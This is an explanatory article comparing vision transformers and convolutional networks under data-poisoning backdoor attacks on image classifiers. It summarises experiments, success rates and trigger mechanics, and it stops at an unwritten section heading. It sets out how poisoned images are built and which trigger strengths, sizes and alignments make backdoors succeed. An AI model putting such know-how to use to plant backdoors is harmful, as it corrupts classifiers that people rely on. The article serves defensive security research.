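# Are vision transformers easier to backdoor than convolutional networks? The experiments and why they disagree

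## What a backdoor comparison between the two architectures measures

A backdoor in an image classifier is a learned rule that assigns any picture with a chosen trigger to a class the attacker picked, while other pictures are classified normally. The trigger can be a small square in one corner, a faint overlay or a slight warp of the whole picture. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration with a classifier of US traffic signs that read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it bore a particular sticker. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered signs fell by less than 1%, so a test on ordinary images would have shown little wrong.

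Most image classification uses either convolutional neural networks (CNNs), prominent since about 2012, or vision transformers, which followed in 2020 and borrow their design from language models. Several research groups have put the same trigger into the training data of both and counted how often it works after training. The count depends on the architecture, but also on four things that differ between the published experiments: the kind of trigger, the number of poisoned images, what the network had learned before the attack, and how much of the network the poisoned data could change.

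### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

The usual route is the training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training set, and who can only slip in a few images. To make one, the attacker takes a clean image x, a pattern p, and a mask m that is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, write the poisoned image as

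x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the picture stays as it was, and inside it the pattern replaces the picture. In the simplest attack the attacker then labels x′ with the target class t, whatever it really shows, and adds it to the training set.

The victim now trains as usual. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, in *You Are Catching My Attention*, split the quantity that training minimises into a clean part and a poisoned part:

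Σ (clean images) L(F(x), y) + Σ (poisoned images) L(F(x′), t)

Here F is the network, y the true label, and L the loss, a penalty for wrong answers. Training treats the two sums alike, adjusting one set of weights to reduce both. The trigger is the only feature that the poisoned images share and the clean ones lack, so learning a rule that links it to the target class is an easy way to reduce the second sum. When there are few poisoned images, that sum is a small part of the total and training may leave it high. Asking which architecture is easier to backdoor roughly means asking how readily each one learns the rule under those conditions.

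### Poison rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

The poison rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. It can mislead on its own because it doesn't show how much of the target class is poisoned. A rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, means 5,000 of 50,000 training images. *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024) poisoned only 0.05% of ImageNet, or 600 of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. But all 600 carried the label of a single target class, and an average ImageNet class has about 1,200 training images, so there was about one poisoned image for every two genuine ones in that class.

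The poisoning rate also depends on which images are counted in the denominator. Saha and colleagues added 100 poisoned images to a target class of 800 and gave the rate as 12.5% of the target data, but it was just under 6% of their whole two-class training set. Chen and colleagues used a much lower rate, reaching a success rate above 90% with around 50 poisoned images among some 600,000, or less than 0.01%.

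Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on ordinary test images. It is useful only when measured for both a clean model and the backdoored model, because a large drop would reveal the attack.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images, not already of the target class, that the model assigns to the target class. The exclusion matters more than it may seem to. Take a test set of 10,000 images with 1,000 in each of ten classes, which is how CIFAR-10 is laid out, and let the target class be "truck". A picture of a truck with a trigger pasted on it will probably come out as "truck" whether or not the model has a backdoor. Suppose all 1,000 trucks do:

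| Other images sent to "truck" | ASR over the 9,000 others | Rate over all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 1,800 | 20% | 28% |
| 3,600 | 40% | 46% |
| 8,910 | 99% | 99.1% |

A model with no backdoor scores 10% in the last column. Two models that differ by 20 points appear to differ by 18, and a model that is twice as vulnerable as another appears less than twice as vulnerable. The error is largest at low success rates, where architectures also have room to differ, and nearly disappears at saturation, when there is so much poisoned data that every model's ASR is near 100%. With 1,000 classes of equal size, the error is at most a tenth of a point.

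Published definitions of attack success rate (ASR) differ on whether to count images that already belong to the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), gives a formula that averages over the whole test distribution, including the target class. Yuan and colleagues make triggered images only from other classes. *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), states that ASR and "robust accuracy" (the share of triggered images that still get their true label) cannot sum to more than 1. This is guaranteed only if target-class images are excluded. Otherwise, if the target class is "truck", a triggered truck classified as a truck would count towards both.

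Subramanya and colleagues narrow the question further by giving each backdoor one source class and one target class and computing ASR only on source-class images. For example, they measure how often the trigger makes a model classify a mountain bike as an iPod. Most other comparisons use an all-to-one attack, in which the trigger should make the model assign images of every class to the target class, so a 60% ASR in one design doesn't measure the same thing as a 60% ASR in the other.

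### Local filters, tokens and self-attention

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Gu and colleagues explain that each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small region of the previous layer, and that all units in a channel share the same filter. A filter that responds to a white corner therefore responds to it anywhere in the image. The network can combine information from distant regions only after several layers have widened the area that each unit covers.

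A vision transformer first cuts the image into fixed squares called tokens. A 224-by-224 image and 16-by-16 squares, which are common sizes, give 14 rows of 14, or 196 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, whose distinctive part is self-attention. Self-attention computes a query, a key and a value from every token. It compares each token's query with the keys of all tokens, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and replaces the token's content with the weighted average of the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the dimension of the keys. A token in one corner can therefore use information from the opposite corner in the first block. As Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, attention moves information between tokens, while a small network in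 each block processes every token separately. An extra class token collects the information needed for classification, and the network makes its prediction from that token's final state.

A trigger's position on the token grid affects how many tokens it overlaps. A 16-by-16 white square in the top left corner fills one token. Shifted eight pixels down and eight to the right, it covers a quarter of each of four tokens. The square in the corner is an aligned trigger, meaning a patch trigger that covers only whole tokens. A convolutional network has no token grid, so there is less reason to expect the shift to matter there.

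About ten models recur in the comparisons. Among the convolutional networks, VGG is a plain stack of small filters, and ResNet adds shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. The number after either name, as in VGG16 or ResNet-50, counts layers. BiT (Big Transfer) is an enlarged ResNet pretrained on very large datasets for reuse on other tasks. ConvNeXt is a later convolutional design that adopts several choices from transformers, including larger filters, but has no self-attention.

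ViT is the original vision transformer; its makers pretrained it on 300 million images. DeiT keeps essentially the same design, but its training recipe needs only ImageNet's 1.2 million. Both come in several sizes. The Tiny, Small and Base versions that *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) covers all have 12 blocks and represent each token with 192, 384 and 768 numbers respectively. Swin computes attention inside local windows, which it shifts from layer to layer, and has no class token. CaiT is a deeper relative of DeiT whose special final layers gather information for the class decision.

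Two other designs, PatchConv and ResMLP, fall between the two architectures. PatchConv is convolutional for most of its depth and uses attention only to pool the final features, yet Subramanya and colleagues group it with the transformers. ResMLP splits the image into tokens as ViT does but mixes them with a fixed linear layer instead of self-attention, so it can help separate the effect of attention from the effect of tokens.

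### Triggers, and what the labels say

BadNets is the standard patch trigger, a small pattern pasted over one area of the image. The *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, describes a version that uses a 3-by-3 white square in the lower right corner.

Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a full-size image k into the whole picture: x′ = αk + (1 − α)x, where α is the blend ratio. They used a Hello Kitty cartoon for k, and later work has kept it. They found that ASR rises with α, and they let the attacker use a low ratio in the training images, where someone might notice the overlay, and a higher one at test time. Yuan and colleagues do the same, using 0.02 or 0.04 in training and 0.2 in testing. BackdoorBench uses 0.2 in training. Two results labelled "Blended" may therefore come from training images in which the overlay differs tenfold in strength.

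WaNet adds no new content to the image. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, shift the pixels slightly along a smooth random field, the same field for every image. In their inspection test people misjudged 28.0% of the images when WaNet had made the poisoned ones, against 7.4% for a patch trigger and 5.7% for Blended. This is the usual example of an invisible trigger, a change that people hardly notice. It has a complication, though. Nguyen and Tran saw that networks trained on warped images alone tended to latch on to pixel-level artefacts of the warping, so they added a "noise mode": further images, warped in other ways, that keep their true labels. Wu and colleagues accordingly list WaNet among the attacks that need control of the training process. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, include WaNet while assuming an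 attacker who can add data but cannot change the training setting. The name alone doesn't settle which procedure a study ran. (Doan and colleagues also file WaNet under "blending-based" triggers, so even the family names do not line up between papers.)

In their usual form, all three attacks are dirty-label, meaning the attacker adds the trigger to an image of another class and gives it the target label. A person looking through the training set could spot a sparrow labelled "truck". In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image keeps its correct label.

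The most relevant clean-label attack here is the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack (HTBA) of Saha and colleagues. Its poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class, carry that class's label and show no trigger. The attacker alters them slightly so that a network's internal features for them resemble its features for source-class images with the trigger added. A classifier trained on those features learns to associate the trigger with the target class, even though the trigger never appears in its training images. At test time the attacker pastes on the real trigger, a 30-by-30-pixel square that covers less than 2% of the picture. HTBA has a variable that BadNets lacks, which is the network the attacker uses to compute the features. If that network differs from the victim's, it is called a surrogate model, and the attack's success depends partly on how similar the two are.

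### Three training regimes

With a frozen backbone, the victim keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only the final linear layer, which turns features into class scores. Subramanya and colleagues did this for ten epochs, or passes over the data. The layers that process the image are never trained on poisoned examples, so a high ASR in this setting means that the pretrained features already encoded the trigger in a form that a linear layer could detect. A high ASR therefore reflects the pretraining at least as much as the architecture.

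Full fine-tuning updates all the weights of a pretrained network on the new, partly poisoned data, so the network can learn to detect the trigger given enough poisoned data and long enough training. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models for one epoch at a very low learning rate. Doan and colleagues started from models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, and fine-tuned them on smaller datasets.

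Training from scratch begins with random weights, which removes pretraining as a factor when comparing architectures. But transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than CNNs do and usually need far more data. Doan and colleagues avoided training from scratch because large ViTs and BiT overfit small datasets. Subramanya and colleagues trained a small ViT and a ResMLP from scratch on poisoned ImageNet in the supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024), but they did not include a CNN in that experiment. The training regime also limits which attacks can be used. HTBA works when the victim reuses pretrained features, but Souri, Fowl and colleagues report in *Sleeper Agent* (2021) that it is ineffective against networks trained from scratch.

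### The four verdicts

Subramanya and colleagues conclude that the standard ViT is easier to backdoor than the CNNs they tested. Yuan and colleagues find that the answer depends on the trigger, with transformers more sensitive to patch triggers, especially aligned ones, and more resistant to Blended. A third view is that transformers are harder to backdoor when the attacker poisons little data. This is consistent with the remark by Karayalçin and colleagues that low poison rates generally fail on the ViTs they studied. Doan and colleagues consider both families highly vulnerable, with little difference between them.

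## The case that vision transformers are easier to backdoor

The claim that transformers are easier to backdoor rests mainly on one set of experiments by Subramanya and colleagues. They lightly poisoned ImageNet in the same way for seven pretrained networks. The standard ViT had a higher attack success rate than any of the three convolutional networks in all three attacks they tried.

### How the experiment worked

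In each run, Subramanya and colleagues added 600 poisoned images to ImageNet and trained only the final layer. They averaged the results over the ten pairs of source and target classes that Saha and colleagues had used, such as "unicycle" and "partridge".

The attacks were BadNets, WaNet and HTBA. For HTBA, the attacker pastes a 30-by-30-pixel trigger on a source-class image to get s̃, picks a target-class image u, and searches for a third image z:

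minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² subject to ‖z − u‖∞ < ε

Here f gives a network's internal features, and ε limits how far any pixel of z may differ from the same pixel of u.

A 30-pixel square trigger cannot align with a ViT's 16-by-16-pixel tokens, because it always covers some of them only partly. So any advantage HTBA has on the ViT here doesn't come from an exact fit between trigger and tokens.

Because the poisoning dose was light, ASRs ranged from 13% to 82%, far enough from saturation for differences between the networks to show. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022), the preprint from which this work grew, reports an ASR of 0% for every clean model tested, so confusion between the two classes explains almost none of the successes.

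| Network | Clean accuracy (clean → backdoored) | BadNets ASR | HTBA ASR | WaNet ASR | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.6 → 71.4% | 63.0% | 55.0% | 12.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet18 | 66.7 → 66.4% | 56.2% | 41.8% | 26.0% | 41.3% |
| ResNet50 | 73.9 → 73.6% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 32.2% | 39.8% |
| ViT-Base | 79.1 → 79.5% | 69.6% | 61.4% | 41.8% | 57.6% |
| CaiT | 82.3 → 82.1% | 68.7% | 81.6% | 29.3% | 59.9% |
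| PatchConv | 82.1 → 81.8% | 46.2% | 38.4% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| ResMLP | 74.8 → 76.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 27.8% | 26.0% |

The backdoored accuracy is an average over the three attacks.

The best argument for the claim is how consistent these numbers are. ViT-Base has a higher ASR than all three convolutional networks under all three attacks, by margins of 6 to 29 points. CaiT has the higher ASR in eight of its nine comparisons. The exception is WaNet, where its ASR is about three points below ResNet50's. One attack shows the trigger in training, one hides it, and one uses no patch, so a peculiarity of one kind of trigger is unlikely to explain why the transformers have the higher ASR in nearly every comparison.

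ViT-Base also has a higher ASR on most single pairs, at least for HTBA. In the supplement by Subramanya and colleagues, its ASR is higher than ResNet50's on nine of the ten pairs and equal on the tenth, "hotdog" to "toyshop", at 60%. It is higher than ResNet18's on eight. The gap between ViT-Base and ResNet50 varies widely. For "electric locomotive" to "tiger beetle" the ASR is 84% on ViT-Base and 28% on ResNet50, while for "lighter" to "bee" it is 58% and 52%. Each percentage comes from only about 50 validation images, so the smaller differences between pairs mean little.

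Under WaNet, ResMLP's accuracy on ordinary images is oddly high at 77.8%, three points above the clean model's, and ViT-Base gains almost two points. Adding 600 warped and mislabelled photographs is unlikely to improve a 1,000-class classifier, so the WaNet runs probably differed from the clean baseline in something besides the poison. This makes the WaNet column slightly less reliable.

### Which transformers, and which convolutional networks

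Subramanya and colleagues write in their abstract that ViT is the least robust architecture and ResMLP the most robust. But CaiT has a higher average ASR in their results than ViT-Base (59.9% against 57.6%), and they acknowledge in the body of the paper that CaiT is "slightly less robust". CaiT's average is higher only because of HTBA, where its ASR of 81.6% is 20 points above ViT-Base's. Over BadNets and WaNet alone, ViT-Base averages 55.7% and CaiT 49.0%. Neither model is clearly the least robust, but this hardly matters for the wider claim, since both are transformers built around self-attention.

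VGG16 is a bigger problem for the claim that transformers are more vulnerable. Under BadNets its ASR is 63.0%, nearer to ViT-Base (69.6%) than to ResNet50 (52.4%). The pattern is stronger under HTBA, where VGG16 is 6 points below ViT-Base and 20 above ResNet50. So with patch triggers, two convolutional networks can differ more from each other than one of them does from the transformer. The gap between ViT-Base and convolutional networks would look modest in a study that tested only VGG16 and large in one that tested only ResNet50. Under WaNet the order of the three convolutional networks changes completely, and VGG16 goes from the most vulnerable of them to the least, with an ASR of 12.8%. None of the three can therefore represent convolutional networks in general.

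PatchConv presents the opposite problem among the transformers. Although it uses attention pooling, its average ASR of 40.0% falls between those of ResNet50 and ResNet18, and under BadNets its ASR is lower than that of all three convolutional networks. Most of PatchConv's depth is convolutional, so this result makes more sense if vulnerability comes from the many layers that build the features than if any use of attention is enough to cause it.

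ResMLP splits the image into tokens, as ViT does, yet it has by far the lowest average ASR, so using tokens does not by itself make a network easy to backdoor. But ResMLP's advantage comes from patch triggers, and under WaNet, VGG16 and ResNet18 both have lower ASRs.

Of the seven networks, CaiT and ViT-Base have average ASRs near 60%, four others fall between 40% and 44%, and ResMLP is at 26%. These results support saying that CaiT and ViT-Base are easier to backdoor than the three convolutional networks, but seven models are too few to show that transformers in general are, particularly as the networks also differ in their pretraining. Subramanya and colleagues concede that training and augmentation may vary between architectures, and they regard comparisons among the transformers alone as better evidence about the effect of particular components.

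### The proposed explanation

Subramanya and colleagues hypothesize that vision transformers are more vulnerable because self-attention and the transformer blocks preserve low-level features of the image, such as edges and small patterns, deep into the network. This would fit the frozen-backbone design well, since the final layer receives only the last block's output. A linear layer can connect a small trigger to the target class if the trigger's detail survives that far, but it has less to use if earlier layers have blurred the trigger into the rest of the image.

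Subramanya and colleagues tested the idea in their supplement by pasting a patch on a random half of ImageNet and training a linear classifier on each network's features to detect the patched images. If the hypothesis is right, the networks with the highest detection accuracy should also have the highest ASR. ViT had the highest of both, but the supplement is inconsistent about VGG16. In the main text of the supplement, VGG16 has a relatively high detection accuracy and a lower ASR, whereas in the plot's caption it has the lowest detection accuracy and one of the highest ASRs. The caption agrees better with VGG16's results for patch triggers. If the caption is correct, VGG16 is a counterexample, because it is easy to backdoor even though the patch is hard to detect from its features. Subramanya and colleagues do not consider the test conclusive.

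Another observation gives the hypothesis some indirect support. Subramanya and colleagues took models backdoored with HTBA and applied interpretation methods, which estimate which parts of a picture led to the classification. They used GradRollout for the transformers and Grad-CAM for the convolutional networks, then measured the overlap between the most important region and the trigger on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.66 for CaiT and 0.47 for ViT-Base, but 0.19 for VGG16 and 0.04 for ResNet50. The transformers' decisions therefore seem to depend on the small area containing the trigger. This would be expected if the trigger remained distinct through the network, but also if attention simply gave a few tokens a large weight. The comparison is also less direct because they used different methods for the two families. On ResNet18 they tried two alternatives to Grad-CAM, and neither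 found the trigger any better.

This has a practical consequence that complicates the verdict. When Subramanya and colleagues covered the most important region with a black square and classified the picture again, the order of the architectures reversed:

| Network | HTBA ASR without blocking | HTBA ASR with blocking | Backdoored model's clean accuracy, without → with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
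| VGG16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6 → 59.0% |
| ResNet18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7 → 55.4% |
| ResNet50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9 → 63.5% |
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0 → 76.9% |
| CaiT | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.7 → 74.2% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3 → 76.0% |

ViT-Base was easier to backdoor than ResNet50, but it was also much easier to protect afterwards, and protecting it reduced accuracy less. The protection works only if the trigger is a patch that can be covered. Against WaNet, which uses no patch, blocking lowered ViT-Base's attack success rate only from 41.8% to 36.0%, and blocking a random region lowered it to 39.6%.

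*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite mechanism, in which global attention can hinder the attacker. It examines backdoors in semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a picture. On this view, the exchange of information among all tokens in ViT-Base and DeiT can weaken the signal of a small local trigger, which may not dominate attention consistently from one scene to the next. Swin, whose attention stays inside local windows, would pick up such a trigger more reliably and so behave more like the convolutional ConvNeXt. This account is also a hypothesis, and segmentation is a different task. Still, the two proposals start from the same property of self-attention and predict opposite effects, so a plausible mechanism is not enough to settle the question. Subramanya and colleagues ran a more direct experiment, in which replacing a small ViT's attention layers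 with fixed mixing layers lowered its ASR.

### From the 2022 preprint to the 2024 paper

The claim that ViTs are easier to backdoor than CNNs came later than much of the data. Subramanya and colleagues submitted their preprint on 16 June 2022, and its main point was that ViTs can be backdoored at all. They compared six networks under HTBA and tested BadNets only on ViT-Base, and they did not include WaNet or ResMLP. They already reported the HTBA figures of 61.4% for ViT-Base and 34.8% for ResNet50, but they described ViTs as vulnerable "similar to observations made in CNNs" and ended by encouraging others to study how the two families compare.

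*Are vision transformers more robust than CNNs for Backdoor attacks?*, an undated intermediate version, already ranks ViT as least robust and ResMLP as most robust in its abstract. The 2024 paper keeps that ranking and adds BadNets results for the other networks, the whole WaNet column and ResMLP. Together, these additions show a pattern where there had been only a single comparison.

The original row for CaiT also changed between the preprint and the 2024 paper. Its clean accuracy fell from 85.3% to 82.3% and its HTBA ASR from 83.9% to 81.6%, while its figures with the blocking defence stayed the same. The change is small, and CaiT remains far above the rest. CaiT already had a higher HTBA ASR than ViT-Base in the preprint, before anyone called ViT the least robust architecture.

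The supplement to the 2024 paper tests other attacks. With Blended, over five pairs, the ASR was 86.0% on ViT-Base and 62.0% on ResMLP. With a BadNets attack that used five source classes instead of one, the ASR was 59.0% on ViT-Base and 21.4% on ResMLP. Neither experiment included a convolutional network, so the results add evidence that ViT is easier to backdoor than ResMLP, but not that it is easier to backdoor than convolutional networks.

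### How later papers cite the result

Later papers have drawn different lessons from this work. Yuan and colleagues wrote in 2023, before the enlarged version appeared, that earlier backdoor studies of ViTs had not systematically compared them with convolutional networks. *Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion* (2024) cites the work only as a demonstration that patch triggers succeed on ViTs. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the blocking defence, and credits Yuan and colleagues with finding that ViTs are more sensitive than convolutional networks to triggers that fill a token.

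*Megatron* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites Subramanya and colleagues for what sounds like the reverse of their conclusion, that attacks designed for convolutional networks have a "relatively low attack success rate" on vision transformers. The two statements are compatible because an HTBA success rate of 61.4% on a vision transformer is higher than ResNet50's 34.8% but lower than the 90% or more that *Megatron* reports for an attack tailored to transformers. Gong and colleagues are asking how much a specialised attack could gain, not how the architectures rank under the same attack. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* follows Subramanya and colleagues in attacking ViTs with BadNets, but a 1% poison rate failed on its two smaller models and had to be raised to 10%.

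The most direct challenge comes from *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks* (2024), in which Lee, Tsai and colleagues cite the work with approval and summarise it as showing that ResMLP is more robust than either convolutional networks or ViTs. Among other models, they trained a ResNet18 and a Tiny DeiT from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The ResNet was the easier target on both datasets. Its average attack success rate was 91.5% over 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.3% for the DeiT, and 80.5% over ten attacks on GTSRB, compared with 63.4%.

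Much of that gap comes from invisible triggers. On CIFAR-10, BadNets almost always succeeded on both Lee and colleagues' ResNet (100%) and their DeiT (99.4%). WaNet, with 5% of the training images poisoned (2,500 images), succeeded 94.5% of the time on the ResNet and 27.4% on the DeiT. On ImageNet, where both models had clean accuracy of about 70%, BadNets was more successful on the DeiT (95.5% against 75.9%), but Blended was more successful on the ResNet (98.6% against 92.2%). The BadNets result on ImageNet agrees with the ranking by Subramanya and colleagues, but the WaNet result on CIFAR-10 reverses it.

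## The case that the answer depends on the trigger

When Lee and colleagues tested a ResNet and a DeiT on ImageNet, which network was easier to backdoor depended on whether the trigger was BadNets or Blended. Yuan and colleagues had found the same reversal a year earlier by varying the trigger while keeping the networks and training fixed. They concluded that transformers are more sensitive than convolutional networks to patch triggers and more resistant to blended ones. Their data support both conclusions, but each depends on a condition that this summary omits.

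### Six triggers on four networks

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the official ImageNet versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DeiT-Tiny (DeiT-T) and DeiT-Small (DeiT-S) for one epoch each, at a learning rate of 0.00001, on ImageNet data with a poison rate of 10%. They used roughly 120,000 poisoned images, which is 200 times the 600 that Subramanya and colleagues used and about a hundred times the number of genuine images in an average class.

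Four of the triggers were white squares that differed in size or in the position of their top left corner. The other two were Hello Kitty overlays, blended into the training images at a ratio of 0.02 or 0.04. The table gives the attack success rates and how each trigger lines up with the DeiTs' 16-pixel tokens.

| Trigger | Tokens covered | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
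| 16-pixel square at (0,0) | one whole | 91.5% | 94.1% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| 24-pixel square at (0,0) | one whole, three in part | 92.7% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 96.6% |
| 32-pixel square at (0,0) | four whole | 93.5% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| 16-pixel square at (8,8) | a quarter of each of four | 92.4% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Overlay, ratio 0.02 | all, very faintly | 94.8% | 94.7% | 21.2% | 21.6% |
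| Overlay, ratio 0.04 | all, faintly | 99.2% | 99.9% | 91.5% | 94.8% |

With the squares at (0,0), both DeiTs have a higher ASR than both ResNets at every size. The margins are small, as expected near saturation. DeiT-T is 4 to 5 points above ResNet-18, and DeiT-S is 1 to 3 points above ResNet-50. Subramanya and colleagues, who poisoned far less, found ViT-Base 13 to 17 points above the same two ResNet designs under BadNets. Patch triggers therefore had a higher ASR on transformers in both studies, despite differences in the transformers, doses and training regimes used.

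### The faint overlay is a threshold

The biggest gap in the table is at a ratio of 0.02, where the ResNets reach an ASR of about 95% and the DeiTs about 21%. Doubling the ratio adds 70 points to DeiT-T's ASR and 73 to DeiT-S's, leaving them only 5 to 8 points behind the ResNets. Somewhere between 0.02 and 0.04, the overlay becomes strong enough for a DeiT to learn in one epoch. The 0.02 row alone would therefore overstate how well transformers resist blended triggers.

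It helps to put the ratios in terms of brightness. Blending changes a pixel x by α(k − x), where k is the matching pixel of the cartoon. On the usual scale of 0 to 255 the change is therefore at most about 5 levels at a ratio of 0.02 and about 10 at 0.04, and for most pixels it is smaller. The ResNets learned both versions, so the experiment shows that their threshold is lower than the DeiTs' without showing where it is. Finding it would take ratios below 0.02. (ResNet-18 also paid for its success at 0.02 with a ten-point drop in clean accuracy, so it may have learned a rather crude rule.)

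The attack on DeiT-T has a similarly abrupt threshold for the amount of poisoned data. In a separate test with the 16-pixel aligned square, Yuan and colleagues found an ASR of 94.2% at a poison rate of 2%, or about 24,000 images, but only 0.02% at a rate of 1%. So the greater sensitivity to patch triggers also depends on the poison rate. They ran that series only on DeiT-T, so it is unclear whether a ResNet would have failed at the same point.

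Thresholds like these make it risky to generalise from one setting. A researcher who tested only a ratio of 0.02 would conclude that the architectures differ enormously. At BackdoorBench's training ratio of 0.2, both families should be well past the threshold and the gap should be modest.

### Training on a faint overlay and testing on a strong one

The blended rows are also harder to interpret because Yuan and colleagues tested both overlays at a ratio of 0.2, which changes a pixel by up to 51 levels. The results therefore depend both on whether the network learns to detect the faint training overlay and on whether it responds the same way to one five or ten times as strong.

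An ASR of 21% could mean that a DeiT failed to learn the overlay during training, or that it learned a feature so specific to the faint version that the strong one did not activate it. Testing the same models with the faint overlay, at 0.02, would distinguish the two, but the comparison includes only tests at 0.2.

Other results from Yuan and colleagues make the first explanation somewhat more likely. They also developed BadViT, an attack that optimises a one-token trigger to draw as much of the network's attention as possible. For a less visible variant, they capped how far the trigger could change any pixel. A DeiT-T trained on a trigger with a cap of 4/255 also responded to stronger triggers, with an ASR of 96.4% at 32/255 and 99.7% at 64/255. But when the model was trained at 64/255, the 4/255 trigger succeeded only 0.1% of the time. So this transformer could generalise from faint triggers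 to stronger ones, at least for some triggers.

The analogy is loose, though, because Yuan and colleagues optimised the trigger for each cap separately, so the strong triggers are not just amplified copies of the faint one. When they tested the model trained at 4/255 on a trigger with no cap, the ASR was only 10.9%. A DeiT that had learned the 0.02 overlay might still have failed to recognise it at ten times the strength. The DeiTs trained at 0.04 did recognise the overlay at the test ratio, but that was only five times the strength they were trained on.

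Karayalçin and colleagues, who studied backdoors inside ViT-Base models, explain that a faint overlay would be hard for a transformer to learn because it looks different in every token. One token gets part of an ear and another gets plain background, so the network has to detect a different feature at each position. By contrast, a trigger such as WaNet's warping causes small disturbances that the network can detect in each token separately.

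One of their experiments fits this account. They averaged the difference between a network's internal activations for triggered and clean images to get a single direction, then removed that direction from the weights. This lowered the ASR to below 5% for every attack and dataset they tried except Blended on CIFAR-100. A trigger that the network represents with many separate features should be harder to remove this way. The support is partial, though, because the same procedure did remove the Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10.

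The account also does not explain the gap between the architectures very well. It gives a reason why an overlay should be harder for a ViT to learn than a uniform disturbance, but little reason why ResNets learned the overlay so easily. Each region of a convolutional network's input also contains a different fragment of the cartoon, and Karayalçin and colleagues studied only transformers.

### Squares that straddle tokens

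The DeiTs are more vulnerable than ResNets of similar accuracy to a 16-pixel square trigger when it lines up with their patch grid at (0,0), but not when it moves to (8,8), out of alignment. The move lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by 5.2 points for DeiT-T and 2.3 for DeiT-S, while both ResNets' ASRs rise slightly. The DeiTs end up just below the ResNets, at 91.1% against 92.4% for the smaller pair and 94.0% against 94.6% for the larger.

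The ResNets serve as a control, because their attack success rate should also have fallen if the new position had simply made the square harder to detect. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the transformers' extra sensitivity applies to aligned triggers.

The 24-pixel square fills the first token but also covers half of each of two others and a quarter of a fourth. DeiT-T's ASR is still 97.1%, higher than with the aligned 16-pixel square, so spilling over a token boundary evidently does no harm by itself. The 24-pixel square is also bigger, though, and bigger squares helped every network. All three successful squares fill at least one token completely. If whole coverage is what counts, the condition is easier to meet than strict alignment. Even the 30-pixel HTBA square, which is never aligned, contains at least one whole token in 225 of its 256 possible offsets from the grid.

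The loss at (8,8) may have another cause. In *One Pixel is All I Need*, Deng and Zhou (2024) trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poison rate, placing a white square of 4 by 4 pixels at 13 points along the diagonal of a 16-pixel token. The square always stayed within the token, but the ASR still varied. It was 93.5% in the top left corner, about 97% or 98% at most points near the middle, and 96.3% in the bottom right corner. They connect this with a map of how strongly the output responds to a change in each pixel, summed over 1,000 images. In standard ViTs, the response is stronger at the centre of a token than at its edges. The shifted square of Yuan and colleagues puts one piece in a corner of each of four tokens, so the position of those pieces may explain some of the loss.

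These differences are small enough for chance to matter. One of the 13 data points in Deng and Zhou's series has an ASR of 99.5%, while the points on either side have 96.6% and 97.1%, and they warn that results vary from one training run to the next. A fluctuation of two or three percentage points is as large as the whole drop for DeiT-S at (8,8), though DeiT-T's drop is harder to attribute to chance.

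*TrojViT* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022) provides some further evidence that position matters. On a ViT, a trigger in one piece had an ASR of 89.6% in one position and 94.7% in another, while a trigger split across carefully chosen tokens had 99.9%. The attack alters the network's weights in memory and doesn't poison training data, so these numbers are not comparable with those above. Zheng and colleagues expected position to make little difference on a convolutional network, and Yuan and colleagues found roughly that with the ResNets in their comparison.

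Yuan and colleagues explain the effect of alignment through self-attention. In DeiT-T, attention to the square's location, averaged over all layers, rises clearly when the square is aligned, but not when it straddles tokens or when the trigger is an overlay. This rise could plausibly explain a few points of ASR, but it can't be what makes the backdoor possible, because the straddling square still succeeds 91% of the time without a clear rise in attention.

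### Trigger size relative to tokens

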